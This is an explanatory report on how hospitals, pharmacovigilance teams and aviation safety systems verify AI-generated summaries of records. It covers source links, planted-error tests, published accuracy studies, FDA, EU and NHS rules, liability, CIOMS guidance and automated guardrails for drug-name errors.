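For high-risk statements, the screen could show the source passage and have the reviewer answer a specific question about it before seeing the summary's wording. For apixaban, the reviewer might have to choose between "planned", "taken", "stopped" and "not clear". A reviewer who read sentence 13 would probably choose "planned" and then notice that the summary reports a restart. None of these experiments tested this approach, and it would take too long to do for every sentence.

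#### Planted errors

A hospital can measure vigilance by putting known errors into test summaries and counting how many the reviewers catch. The experiments by Irons and Beck used the same technique. But there is little evidence on whether regular tests of this kind improve clinical review. Beck's participants didn't become more careful after three wrong values, so a few planted errors at the start of a session may not be enough to keep people alert.

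The result depends on which errors the hospital plants. A test with only wrong digits would make reviewers look better than they are, given the catch rates of 82% and 31% in Beck's experiment. A useful set would include plans reported as events, outdated drug lists and missing conditions. It should also be large enough to give a precise score. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%.

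Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and find 40 real ones in the same batch, the batch probably contained about 50 real errors (40 / 0.80), so about 10 remain. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, but subtle clinical errors may well be harder to find.

The test summaries must stay out of the patient's chart, where a planted error could injure someone. The safest method is to use copies of old summaries in a separate system and show reviewers every planted error after they finish.

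## How are AI summaries of patient records verified in hospitals, and what do regulators ask?

A doctor may read an AI summary before an appointment and then close it without anyone signing it. The doctor may also use it as a draft for a discharge summary, which goes into the chart and to the patient's GP. Someone has to sign the discharge summary, and later clinicians will treat it as a source record. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, from a Dutch academic hospital, cites earlier research linking better discharge letters to fewer complications, and late or inadequate letters to a higher risk of medication errors and avoidable readmissions.

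### From the record to a signature

#### Which notes go in

Before anyone can check a summary, software has already decided what the model reads. Hospitals make this choice in different ways:

| Hospital | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| UC San Diego, 2024 test | Notes the user picks from three types: discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes |
| Saint-Luc, Brussels | Up to 20 signed hospital documents within a limit of 50,000 characters, the 10 most recent documents from a regional network, and coded data such as allergies and medications |
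| Stanford, 2025 pilot | The admission history and the latest note for a first draft, then the other notes in date order |

The first row comes from Kahl and colleagues. The second describes an assistant that Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel built for the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a teaching hospital of the University of Louvain, and reported in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025). The third comes from TechTarget.

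Each rule leaves something out. Accepting only signed documents keeps out unfinished notes, but the newest information is often in a note nobody has signed yet. The 50,000-character limit is roughly 8,000 words, about a seventh of the median emergency patient's chart in the Wisconsin study. For most of the Saint-Luc pilot, the assistant also couldn't read documents from outside the hospital. In the invented apixaban example, it would have had access to the hospital's plan to restart the drug but not the GP's note about stopping it.

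Some gaps are accidental. A Saint-Luc physician noticed that the assistant seemed to have imaging reports but no pathology results. The team traced this to results that the record system had indexed incorrectly.

#### How the links appear

At Saint-Luc, each answer comes with a list of the documents the assistant consulted, with titles and dates. Physicians can click on a document to open it in a tab inside the record system. But the list covers the answer as a whole, so a physician who doubts one sentence may have to look through 20 documents to find its source.

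Stanford's MedAgentBrief is more precise. According to epocrates, it linked each statement to its source note, but the reader still has to find the right sentence in that note.

#### Who checks

The doctor responsible for the patient usually checks the AI-generated draft. Stanford University (2026) describes how the 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received a secure email every morning for ten weeks with a draft discharge summary for each of their patients. They could use, edit or ignore the drafts.

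In teaching hospitals, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a senior attending physician often both read a summary. NYU Langone Health tested a summarization tool built into Epic's record software on 100 general medicine admissions, in a study published as *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025). According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones, but attending physicians then flagged more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts. A hospital that counts fewer edits as a success therefore can't tell whether a draft was good or the first reader missed its errors. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) also reports that errors got past physicians and reached patients.

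#### What to store and how to correct it

The signed text must be in the chart, but to investigate an error later, the hospital also needs the AI draft, the reviewer's changes, the versions of the source notes used, and the model version. Running the model again may not reproduce the draft. In the Mount Sinai study described below, only 37.9% of regenerated summaries had the same meaning as their first version.

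Saint-Luc keeps a version history of its models and logs who accessed which data. But the application doesn't keep the retrieved patient data once a session ends, so an investigator would have to rebuild the model's input from the record system.

For the invented apixaban summary, a useful history might look like this:

| Time | What happened | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March, 09:14 | Draft 1: "Apixaban was restarted after endoscopy [DN-07:s13]." | Summary software |
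| 10 March, 09:31 | Draft 2: "The hospital planned to restart apixaban on 6 March if there was no bleeding [DN-07:s13]. The patient has had black stools since 8 March, and the GP stopped apixaban on 9 March [CN-09:s4]." Reason: draft 1 reported a plan as an event and omitted the later note. | Reviewer |
| 10 March, 09:33 | Signature on draft 2 | Reviewer |
| 11 March, 14:05 | Addendum: "The patient confirms taking apixaban from 6 to 9 March [TN-02:s1]." | Reviewer |

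TN-02 is a new note of a telephone call. The addendum doesn't overwrite the signed text, so anyone who acted on the summary on 10 March can still see the text as it was then. A FHIR Provenance record can identify the software and the reviewer, but the reason for the change needs its own field. Without draft 1, the signed summary would look as if the doctor had written it unaided, and the hospital couldn't count the model's mistakes.

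If an error in the summary comes from the source note, the note's author needs to correct the note too, because otherwise the next summary will repeat the error.

### A visit just attended, or an unknown patient

A doctor who uses an AI scribe has just heard the conversation the draft describes, so they can spot an invented examination from memory and may notice omissions. A doctor reading a summary about a patient they don't know can check it only against the record.

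*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study at the University of California, San Francisco, compared the two kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays of three to six days. Twenty-two attending physicians reviewed them without knowing which were which. As Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports, they rated the two equally good overall. The AI summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the physicians' summaries were just as likely to contain statements with no basis in the notes. The researchers suggest that some of the physicians' unsupported statements came from information they had but hadn't written down, though physicians can also misremember.

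The same thing happened at Saint-Luc when an AI summary stated that doctors were considering palliative care, which appeared nowhere in the record. The attending physician reported this as a hallucination but added that it was true. Any check against the record should reject such a statement, and only someone who knows the patient can tell that it is right. The best correction is to add the missing note to the record and link the statement to it.

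Attending the visit doesn't guarantee a correct note. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarises a trial by Lukac and colleagues that compared two AI scribes with usual documentation. Both scribes improved some measures of burnout but continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), by Asgari and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, reports error rates for AI-written notes of medical consultations. Clinicians compared 450 notes with transcripts of the consultations. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, and 3.45% of the transcript sentences contained information that the notes wrongly left out. The framework classifies each error as a hallucination or an omission and grades it as major or minor, so that developers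 can check whether changing a prompt reduces major errors.

The first rate amounts to 191 sentences, or about four for every ten notes, and the clinicians classed 44% of those sentences as major. At least one of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe. The rates shouldn't be applied to summaries of whole charts, since a single conversation is much shorter and has no older notes to contradict it.

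For an unknown patient, links matter more because the reader has no memory to fall back on.

### What the hospital studies measured

#### Mount Sinai

In August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues posted a preprint about Epic's IP Insights, a summary tool used across Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the main results. The researchers examined 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters. On average, the tool had used 5.8% of the available notes.

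The summaries may have missed far less than 94% of the important information, because charts contain a lot of copied text and a few well-chosen notes can cover a stay. But readers can't judge the choice of notes unless they know which ones were used. If a summary included a line such as "This summary draws on 12 of 207 notes" and listed the 12, a doctor looking for something in the other 195 would know that the summary didn't use them.

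To measure accuracy, the team built an AI-based detector that split the summaries into small units of content and checked each one. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 units in 671 summaries, or about 7 of the 60 units in an average summary.

Yesil Science goes too far in describing all of these as fabricated. The detector's labels agreed with physicians' labels on 96.95% of units in a validation set, but this set had only 295 units from five summaries. The 3.05% disagreement could matter a great deal because the flagged share is under 12%. The true rate would be nearer 9% if every disagreement were a false alarm, and nearer 15% if every one were a missed error. In a separate evaluation of a record search tool at Duke Health, people checked some of the claims an AI judge had flagged as errors and found that the chart supported most of them.

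At Mount Sinai, 97.8% of the clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. An average summary contains several flagged units, so the willingness of nearly half to check so little seems more worrying than the distrust Yesil Science sees in the same figure.

#### London

A study of five London hospitals, published by Goldsmith and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026, produced a much more favourable result. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) gives the figures. Physicians reviewed 649 summaries written by clinicians and 645 written by GPT-4o mini against the full records. The admissions dated from September 2022 to September 2023, and the median stay was three days.

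| Result | AI drafts | Clinicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 3 or higher for potential harm, clinical summary | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Scored 3 or higher for potential harm, plan and requested actions | 26.8% | 51.5% |

Reviewers were also 22.2 percentage points more likely to be willing to sign the AI drafts with minor or no edits. The clinicians' scores suggest that the alternative to an AI summary is often a poor human one. Even so, about a quarter of the AI drafts raised a safety concern.

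Nobody used the drafts to discharge a patient, although the headline uses the word "trial". The reviewers looked back at old cases, so their willingness to sign doesn't show how carefully a busy doctor would have read the draft. The NYU result suggests that the care taken in reading could make a large difference.

*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes developing a prompt template with 43 hospital stays and testing it on 9 others, which clinicians had picked for variety. Another hospital using the same model with a simpler prompt might get worse results.

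#### Saint-Luc

The Saint-Luc study shows that hospitals learn little from voluntary feedback. In the one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians had 482 conversations with the assistant, and summaries were the most common request. The physicians rated only 47 of the 815 answers open to rating, 25 positively and 22 negatively. One complaint was that the assistant had confused preventive with therapeutic doses of blood thinners and mixed up the order of events.

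A positive rating didn't always mean a correct answer. One physician gave a thumbs-up but commented that the assistant had inaccurately transcribed the details of an eye operation.

The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations but submitted only 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of the answers. Griot and colleagues conclude that hospitals may need to check random samples of conversations and use software to look for unsafe answers. They designed the study to measure adoption, not clinical outcomes or time saved.

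#### Did the links help?

| Study | Source links | Effect of the links |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | None mentioned by Yesil Science | No result reported |
| London | None mentioned by Yesil | No result reported |
| Saint-Luc | List of documents with every answer | Not measured |
| *npj* framework | Clinicians compared notes with transcripts | Not measured |
| Stanford pilot | Link from each statement to its note | No separate result reported |

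At Stanford, median documentation time fell by up to 2.9 minutes for five of seven physicians, a difference that could be due to chance. Two thirds of the physicians felt the tool saved them time. These results are for the whole tool, and a version without links might have done as well. A hospital could test whether the links help by giving half its doctors the same drafts without them and comparing the number of errors left in each group's signed summaries.

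### The FDA's test for decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts certain software that helps health professionals make decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA therefore divides decision support into "device" software, which it regulates, and "non-device" software, which it doesn't. Developers can sell non-device software without the FDA's clearance, but non-device status isn't an endorsement.

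FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency applies the law. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and makes a small correction to one issued on 6 January. It isn't legally binding. To fall outside the definition of a device, software must meet all four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
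2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as notes, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software for a decision about a patient.

A summariser that reads only text can usually meet the first two criteria. For instance, it may read a radiologist's written report but not the scan itself. The third criterion covers only software for professionals, so if a hospital had the same software advise patients directly, that function would be a device.

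#### A summary or a recommendation?

The apixaban chart shows the difference:

- **Summary:** "The GP stopped apixaban on 9 March [CN-09:s4]."
- **Options:** "Consider a blood count and a review of the patient's stroke risk before deciding on apixaban."
- **Directive:** "Restart apixaban today."

The second fits the third criterion well because it leaves the decision to the doctor. The third doesn't fit it, since the FDA excludes software that gives a specific treatment directive or replaces the professional's judgement. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers that option for the professional to consider and meets the other criteria.

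The status of a plain summary is less clear. The guidance lists "patient data reports and summaries" among the functions that meet the third criterion, but its two examples are software that recommends assessments before discharge and software that gathers possible care instructions for the discharge papers. According to a footnote, software that *only* displays or prints medical information doesn't count as decision support. An LLM that condenses hundreds of notes into a page does more than display them, but it may not recommend anything.

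The closest example in the FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software is a program that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary with a diagnostic recommendation, which a professional then revises and finalises. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for this software unless it also analyses the image or draws on information from unreliable sources. None of the guidance's examples is an LLM that summarises a whole chart. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the guidance doesn't address, although the guidance does mention AI as one of the methods a developer may have to describe.

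#### Are source links enough?

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends four kinds of information. Links supply part of it:

| What the FDA recommends | What a link contributes | What the developer still has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose, the intended users and the intended patients | Nothing | A clear statement of each |
| The inputs the software needs, why they matter and how good they must be | The source of one statement | The types of notes it reads and excludes |
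| A plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and its validation | Nothing | Test results, including the groups of patients the tests covered |
| Relevant facts about this patient, and what is missing or unknown | The patient's own note | A list of missing, unreadable or unexpected data |

Links alone therefore don't satisfy these recommendations. Developers may use another approach if it still enables independent review, but a link to a fact doesn't explain how the software got from that fact to its advice. For example, a link to "black stools since 8 March" shows why bleeding is a concern, but not why the software ranked one blood test above another.

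In one of the FDA's examples, software ranks treatments for depression and clearly identifies the information it took from the patient's record. It still fails the fourth criterion because it doesn't provide the full studies behind the ranking or show which of them best match the patient. In another example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram and fails partly because it doesn't adequately disclose what it took from the record. Links would fix that problem, but the developer would still have to explain which factors influenced the suggestions and give details of the training and test data.

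Links come closer to what the FDA wants when a summary makes no recommendation, because the record is the basis for each statement. But in its guidance the FDA also asks for inputs that don't omit material information. A tool that reads 5.8% of the notes without disclosing this would be hard to defend, however good its links are.

The FDA also considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for its output. It also cites automation bias, which it expects to be worse when people must act urgently. So the same summariser might qualify if its developer intended it for preparing routine appointments, but fail if it was intended for treating patients who are bleeding heavily. The FDA hasn't explained when a decision becomes "time critical", as Covington points out, which leaves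 emergency departments in an uncertain position.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software is designed to let doctors do. It doesn't require evidence that doctors open the links, although the FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability. In its guidance, the FDA also recommends putting the most relevant information first and offering further detail on request, which is a reason not to put a citation after every few words.

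### European Union rules

EU law has no matching exemption for software that lets a doctor review the basis for its output. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the treatment of software depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends it to do. A program that only stores records or finds a requested document is generally not a device. One that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. Source links can help the manufacturer show that its product is safe, but they don't exempt it from the regulation.

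Hospitals that build their own software can use a different route under Article 5(5) of the regulation, which lets them make and use a device internally if it meets requirements for safety, performance and quality management. They can't sell the device to another hospital under this exemption. Saint-Luc notified the Belgian medicines agency of its assistant as an in-house device under this article, and considers it equivalent to class IIa.

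The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Those for high-risk AI in medical devices don't yet apply in December 2026. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028. They will include technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. The logs would help an investigator find out which model produced a summary, though the Act doesn't specifically require a link from each sentence to its source.

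Saint-Luc has already prepared for the Act's high-risk rules by documenting the assistant's limits, tracking changes to the model and training users. It is debatable whether those rules apply, because under the Act a medical device is high-risk only if an outside body must assess it, and in-house devices don't normally need that assessment.

### NHS England

NHS England's most relevant guidance, from April 2025, covers AI scribes. It distinguishes software that only transcribes speech from software that uses generative AI to summarise. Summarising software probably counts as a medical device and needs at least class I status with the UK's device regulator, the MHRA. Manufacturers usually declare their own class I products compliant, so this requirement is less strict than class IIa in the EU.

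Under the guidance, hospitals should also assess the effect on patients' privacy and follow two clinical safety standards. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation using the product. Under both, a named clinical safety officer oversees a log of hazards and the measures taken against them. For the apixaban summary, the log could list "the summary reports a planned restart as a completed one" as a hazard, with a required check of every statement about blood thinners as the safeguard. Clinicians must review a scribe's output before it enters the record.

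The scribe guidance doesn't directly cover software like the London team's, which drafts discharge summaries from existing notes. The two safety standards apply to such software when the NHS uses it in patient care, but neither requires sentence-level links. Device law also applies if the software has a medical purpose.

### Who answers for a signed summary that is wrong?

The clinician who signs a summary takes professional responsibility for it, regardless of who or what drafted it. Saint-Luc introduced its assistant on the basis that clinical responsibilities would stay the same. A doctor who signs "Apixaban was restarted" without opening a one-sentence source would struggle to argue that the software misled them. Links to sources may weaken that defence because they make checking easy.

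The hospital and the developer may also be liable for the error, along with the signer. In a negligence claim, a hospital is usually liable for the mistakes of the staff it employs, and NHS England warns organisations in its guidance that they may still be liable for claims over the use of AI scribes. A hospital can also be at fault for its own decisions, such as choosing a tool that skips outside notes without telling its doctors. The developer may be liable if the product was defective. A new EU Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent. In the United States, the rules vary by state, and the FDA's guidance doesn't address malpractice.

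The stored history helps distinguish these cases. If note CN-09 never reached the model, the hospital's choice of inputs or the developer's software may be to blame. If the model received the note but left it out, the reviewer could have caught the omission only by checking records that the summary didn't link to. If draft 1 was correct and the reviewer introduced the error, the software isn't at fault.

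Time for checking is the hardest part to assign fairly. *Traceable Text* found that checking even a short summary in full takes far longer than reading it. A hospital that gives its doctors two minutes to sign a much longer summary has effectively decided that they will sign it without checking most of it.

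## How are AI summaries verified in drug-safety and accident reporting?

Drug companies and regulators collect reports of suspected side effects, and safety agencies collect reports of accidents and near misses. The people who check AI summaries of these reports have usually never met the patient or pilot involved, and they depend almost entirely on written records. A hospital doctor, by contrast, can go to see the patient if a summary looks wrong.

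### From a doctor's email to the regulator

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for side effects after they go on sale. Suppose the GP in the invented apixaban example emails the drug's manufacturer:

- Email ER-01, sentence 1: "My 74-year-old patient has had black stools since 8 March while taking apixaban."
- Email ER-01, sentence 2: "I stopped the drug on 9 March and suspect a bleed."
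- Email ER-01, sentence 3: "Blood test to follow."

The company then turns the email into a case:

1. It saves the email and the date of receipt, which starts the clock for reporting.
2. Staff check that the report is valid. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, list four essentials: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and a suspected product. The email has all four.
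3. Staff enter the details in a safety database and code the reaction with a term from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary.
4. They write a case narrative, which tells what happened in order.
5. A medical reviewer judges how serious the reaction was and whether the drug may have caused it.
6. The company sends the regulator an Individual Case Safety Report in a standard electronic format called E2B, which combines coded fields with the narrative.
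7. When the blood test arrives, the company updates the case and sends a new version.

In the EU, companies have 15 days to submit a serious case and 90 days for any other. The US has a 15-day deadline for reactions that are both serious and unexpected.

An AI tool can do most of steps 3 and 4, and both steps can change the meaning of the email. "Melaena" is the medical term for black stools caused by bleeding, so a tool that codes "black stools" as "melaena" has added a diagnosis. If the narrative then describes melaena and links to the coded field, the link will seem to confirm the diagnosis. A reviewer would find the error only by checking the email, where the GP merely suspects a bleed.

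Under Module VI of the EU's guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP), companies should keep the reporter's own words, or an accurate translation, and avoid inferences when they enter the data. An AI-generated narrative should therefore link to the reporter's sentence, and any link to the coded field should be secondary.

### Records and the people who may change them

Four sets of rules cover most of what a company has to keep:

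| Rule | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| US postmarketing reporting rule (21 CFR 314.80) | Keep records of all known adverse drug experiences for 10 years, including raw data and correspondence |
| US electronic records rule (21 CFR Part 11) | Restrict access to authorised people, and keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail that leaves earlier entries readable |
| EU Implementing Regulation 520/2012 | Store safety information so that others can verify it, and keep a product's data until at least 10 years after its authorisation ends |
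| EU GVP Module VI | Keep a trail of all data entered or changed, with the dates and sources of incoming reports and the destinations of outgoing ones |

Authorised staff may correct the case, but each correction adds to its history. If someone changes the start of the black stools from 8 March to 7 March, an inspector must still be able to see the old date, who changed it and when. Nobody may rewrite the GP's email. If the company's doctor doubts that apixaban caused the bleeding, the case should contain both opinions.

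These rules don't require a link from each sentence of the narrative to its source. The audit trail in Part 11, which dates from 1997, covers the entries and actions of human operators, so if a reviewer accepts an AI draft with one click, the trail might show only the reviewer's name. Saving the draft as a separate version, as in the hospital history in the previous section, would show which words came from the software.

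### What CIOMS recommends

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), whose reports have shaped drug-safety practice since the 1980s, gives more specific advice on AI in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025). Experts from regulators, companies and universities wrote the report, which isn't legally binding. According to CIOMS's *Working Group XIV*, the group first met in May 2022 and published the report on 4 December 2025.

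#### Human oversight

The report distinguishes three roles for people. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human "on the loop" helps design the system and then monitors how it runs. A human "in command" decides whether and when to use the system. Companies should match the amount of checking to the harm an undetected mistake could do. To leave people out of the loop entirely, they need a risk assessment that justifies it and measures to limit the risk.

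CIOMS also warns of the "low prevalence effect", in which people are more likely to miss errors when they are very rare. As a system improves, reviewers see fewer mistakes and may become worse at noticing them, which weakens the case for having people check everything forever. But, as in the NYU study, fewer corrections don't prove that the drafts have improved.

#### Transparency

Companies should disclose where they use AI and which data it helped to produce. Experts should weigh a narrative that software generated from coded fields differently from a patient's own description, but the two can look alike on screen. Without disclosure, developers may also use AI-generated text as the correct answers when they train or test the next system.

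CIOMS is sceptical of an LLM's explanations for its own output, since the model may have made them up afterwards. It suggests that companies may prefer explicit links to passages of the input or to source documents. It also suggests testing an LLM's rationale for faithfulness before adding it to the audit trail, though its report doesn't specify a test. This goes further than the hospital rules, which don't address whether the model used the source it cites.

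#### Generated text and versions

A case narrative can be correctly worded in many ways, so no single score can measure its quality. CIOMS describes several measures that developers use together, including overlap with a reference text and the share of key facts, such as drug names, that the generated text keeps. Human evaluation remains the best standard. Developers can also use another LLM as a judge, but it should ideally be a different model from the one being tested, and people usually have to calibrate it.

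Developers can sometimes make an LLM write the same narrative every time by fixing the random numbers it uses. CIOMS points out that this only hides the instability and recommends measuring how much the outputs vary.

The company should document the code, model design, training and test data, and test results for each version in use. In the EU, it should also declare AI components in its Pharmacovigilance System Master File, which describes how the company monitors its products. An inspector could then use the file identifiers, versions and hashes described earlier to match a particular narrative to this documentation.

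### Four cases from practice

CIOMS illustrates its advice with real projects, most of which began before the report existed. The share of outputs checked in these projects ranges from all to almost none.

#### Data extraction with a full human check

One company tested GPT-4 on the intake of new cases. Software first converted the source documents to a uniform format and removed personal details. GPT-4 then filled in a template that included hints about where each piece of information might be, and software matched its answers to the permitted values in the database. The reviewer saw a redacted copy of the source with references and the extracted terms highlighted.

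Four experienced staff members, assigned at random, entered cases by hand or with fields the AI had already filled in. The AI saved an estimated 39% of the time, or about 20 minutes per case, which implies a drop from roughly 51 minutes to 31. Agreement with the expected values ranged from 85% to 100% for clinical studies and from 60% to 100% for patient support programmes, in which companies help patients with their treatment.

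Staff corrected an average of 2.4 of the 69.4 data points in each case. Although this is only 3.5%, a typical case contained more than one mistake, so every case needed checking. These figures exclude any errors that staff missed.

#### Translation, and a possible move to sampling

The second project has run since 2021. A contractor handles reports from 32 countries in 16 languages, and translation into English made up about half the work on foreign-language reports. In a pilot with Portuguese, an AI translator reduced the translation work by about 30%. The company then added Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Spanish. A human translator still checks every translation, and the corrections help train the next version.

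Fewer than 10% of the translations now need correction, so the team is considering checking samples instead of every translation, with the sample size depending on the language. A random check of one translation in ten would leave about 90% of the faulty ones uncorrected. That would be acceptable if the only errors were awkward phrases, but a missing "not" may reverse the outcome of a case. The published figure doesn't separate these two kinds of error.

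The team monitors quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation, and regards 0.6 as equal to a human translator. But dropping one "not" from a long narrative barely changes the score, so BLEU is a poor basis for deciding that people can stop reading. The rate of errors that could change the medical assessment, measured separately for each language, would be a better one.

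Privacy also limits who can trace a summary back to the original report. The contractor removes personal details before translation, and only the local team that received the report can see the original. A medical reviewer at headquarters who doubts a sentence has to ask that team. A link could still include the original sentence's identifier so that the local team can find the sentence quickly.

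#### Answers from a document library

In the third project, staff use an LLM to query hundreds of thousands of internal safety documents. Software retrieves relevant passages, and a GPT-4.1 model writes an answer from them. The model answered a question about the European Medicines Agency's rules on expedited reporting with tables of the requirements and references to the source documents.

Users checked the answers by hand and found them relevant and accurate, but the company collected no formal metrics, so the rate of wrong or incomplete answers is unknown. The company considered the risk to patients low during testing, but it hopes to use the tool to search the medical literature and prepare regular safety reports. Before it does, it needs to measure this rate, including on questions whose answers aren't in the library.

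Retrieval also has to preserve blinding in ongoing clinical trials, so staff who must not know which patients received the drug can't retrieve documents that reveal this. Two people could therefore ask the same question and get different answers, both with valid links, so a saved answer should record whose access rights applied.

In another project, GPT-4 translated questions into SQL, the language for querying databases. It passed 8.3% of the tests when given only a description of the database's structure, and 78.3% when also given a document explaining how the company uses the data. A faulty query might return real cases but leave out others that fit the question. Every link in the summary would work, but the links would not reveal the missing cases, so the reviewer needs to see the query too.

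#### Removing duplicates from millions of reports

One regulator has more than 30 million historical reports and receives about 8,000 new ones a day, too many for people to check individually. It uses software to find reports that describe the same event in the same patient. The software groups these reports, picks the most representative one in each group and leaves the others out of statistical calculations.

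In early tests, an algorithm found 77% of the known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports but only 13% among reports on biological medicines. Later versions did much better. Experts can inspect a group of reports when they study a series of cases, but the regulator has no solid plan yet for checking quality across the whole database.

If the software mistakes reports about two different patients for duplicates and omits one, an AI summary of the remaining cases will be wrong even if every linked statement is right. The omitted reports stay in the database, so a summary could list their identifiers beside the case that represents them.

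### Guardrails for case narratives

Hakim and colleagues, from the drug company GSK and several universities, built automatic checks, which they call guardrails, for an LLM that turns Japanese case reports into English narratives. A "hard" guardrail gives a yes-or-no result, and a "soft" one measures uncertainty.

The team trained mT5-XL, a fairly small model that is now far out of date. Drug-safety experts then assessed its translations of 210 cases. The model's BLEU score was 0.39, which by a common rule of thumb indicates fairly high quality. Yet 59% of the translations had at least one error in a drug name, 60% in a date or time, and 66% in an adverse event. This is strong evidence against relying on BLEU in drug safety.

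#### Is this a case report at all?

The first guardrail works before translation:

1. The model converts the new document into an embedding.
2. Software measures its distance from the most similar case reports in the training data.
3. If the distance is above a chosen limit, the software rejects the document or sends it to a person.

The team tested this with real case reports and 25 other texts, including 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles and 7 fake case reports. When they compared a real report with one of the other texts, the other text had the greater distance about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That could help sort incoming documents, but automatic rejection would be risky. The reports a company most needs to read are unusual ones describing new side effects, and these might also look unlike anything in the training data.

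#### Do the drug names match?

The second guardrail looks for what the team calls a "never event", an error so serious that it should never happen:

1. Software searches the source and the translation for every name in a drug dictionary.
2. It treats a brand name and its generic name as the same drug.
3. It lists any drug that appears in only one of the texts.
4. If the list isn't empty, the case leaves the normal process for correction or human review.

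If the narrative mentions apixaban and warfarin but the source mentions only apixaban, the software flags warfarin. It compares adverse events the same way, using MedDRA terms.

In 20 randomly chosen cases, Hakim and colleagues' guardrail caught every drug name that the model had invented. They say their framework eliminates key errors, but the sample is too small to support that claim. Even if each case had contained one invented name, the result would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

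A misspelled drug name can also pass the check if the narrative spelled it correctly earlier. Adverse events were even harder to check because they often consist of ordinary words. The software found many mismatches even in the human translations used to train the model, so reviewers could face many false alarms.

Like the simpler name checks earlier, this check ignores the rest of the sentence, so "The patient continued apixaban" would pass even against a report that the GP had stopped the drug.

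#### Where is the model unsure?

The third guardrail uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Software calculates their entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

```
entropy = −(p1 × log2 p1 + p2 × log2 p2 + …)

two options at 50% each:  1.00
90% and 10%:              0.47
```

The screen highlights the most uncertain words, with the strongest colour for the top 1%. In theory, the reviewer can then start by checking where the model is most likely to be wrong.

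But translations that the experts judged clinically accurate had *higher* average uncertainty than inaccurate ones. The researchers suggest that the model may have been overconfident when it was wrong. These were averages over whole translations, so highlighting individual words might still be useful. This hasn't been tested, though, and the colours could distract reviewers from mistakes the model made with low uncertainty.

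The team gives a good reason for running such checks before a person reads the text. A reviewer who deletes an invented drug name may still remember it later as part of the case. Based on their evidence, automatically comparing drug names is worthwhile, but highlighting uncertain words isn't ready for routine use yet.

### How far a trace can go in accident reporting

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers, many of whom describe their own mistakes. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter for more details. They then remove names and other identifying information, add the report to a public database and destroy the original. The public version gives the month but not the day, and often replaces the airport's name with "ZZZ".

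A link from an AI summary can therefore lead only to the de-identified report, so the reader can't contact the pilot or find the flight's data recorder. This loss of traceability is deliberate, because many people wouldn't report without confidentiality. NASA doesn't investigate whether each account is true, so "the pilot reported a warning light" is a safer statement than "a warning light came on".

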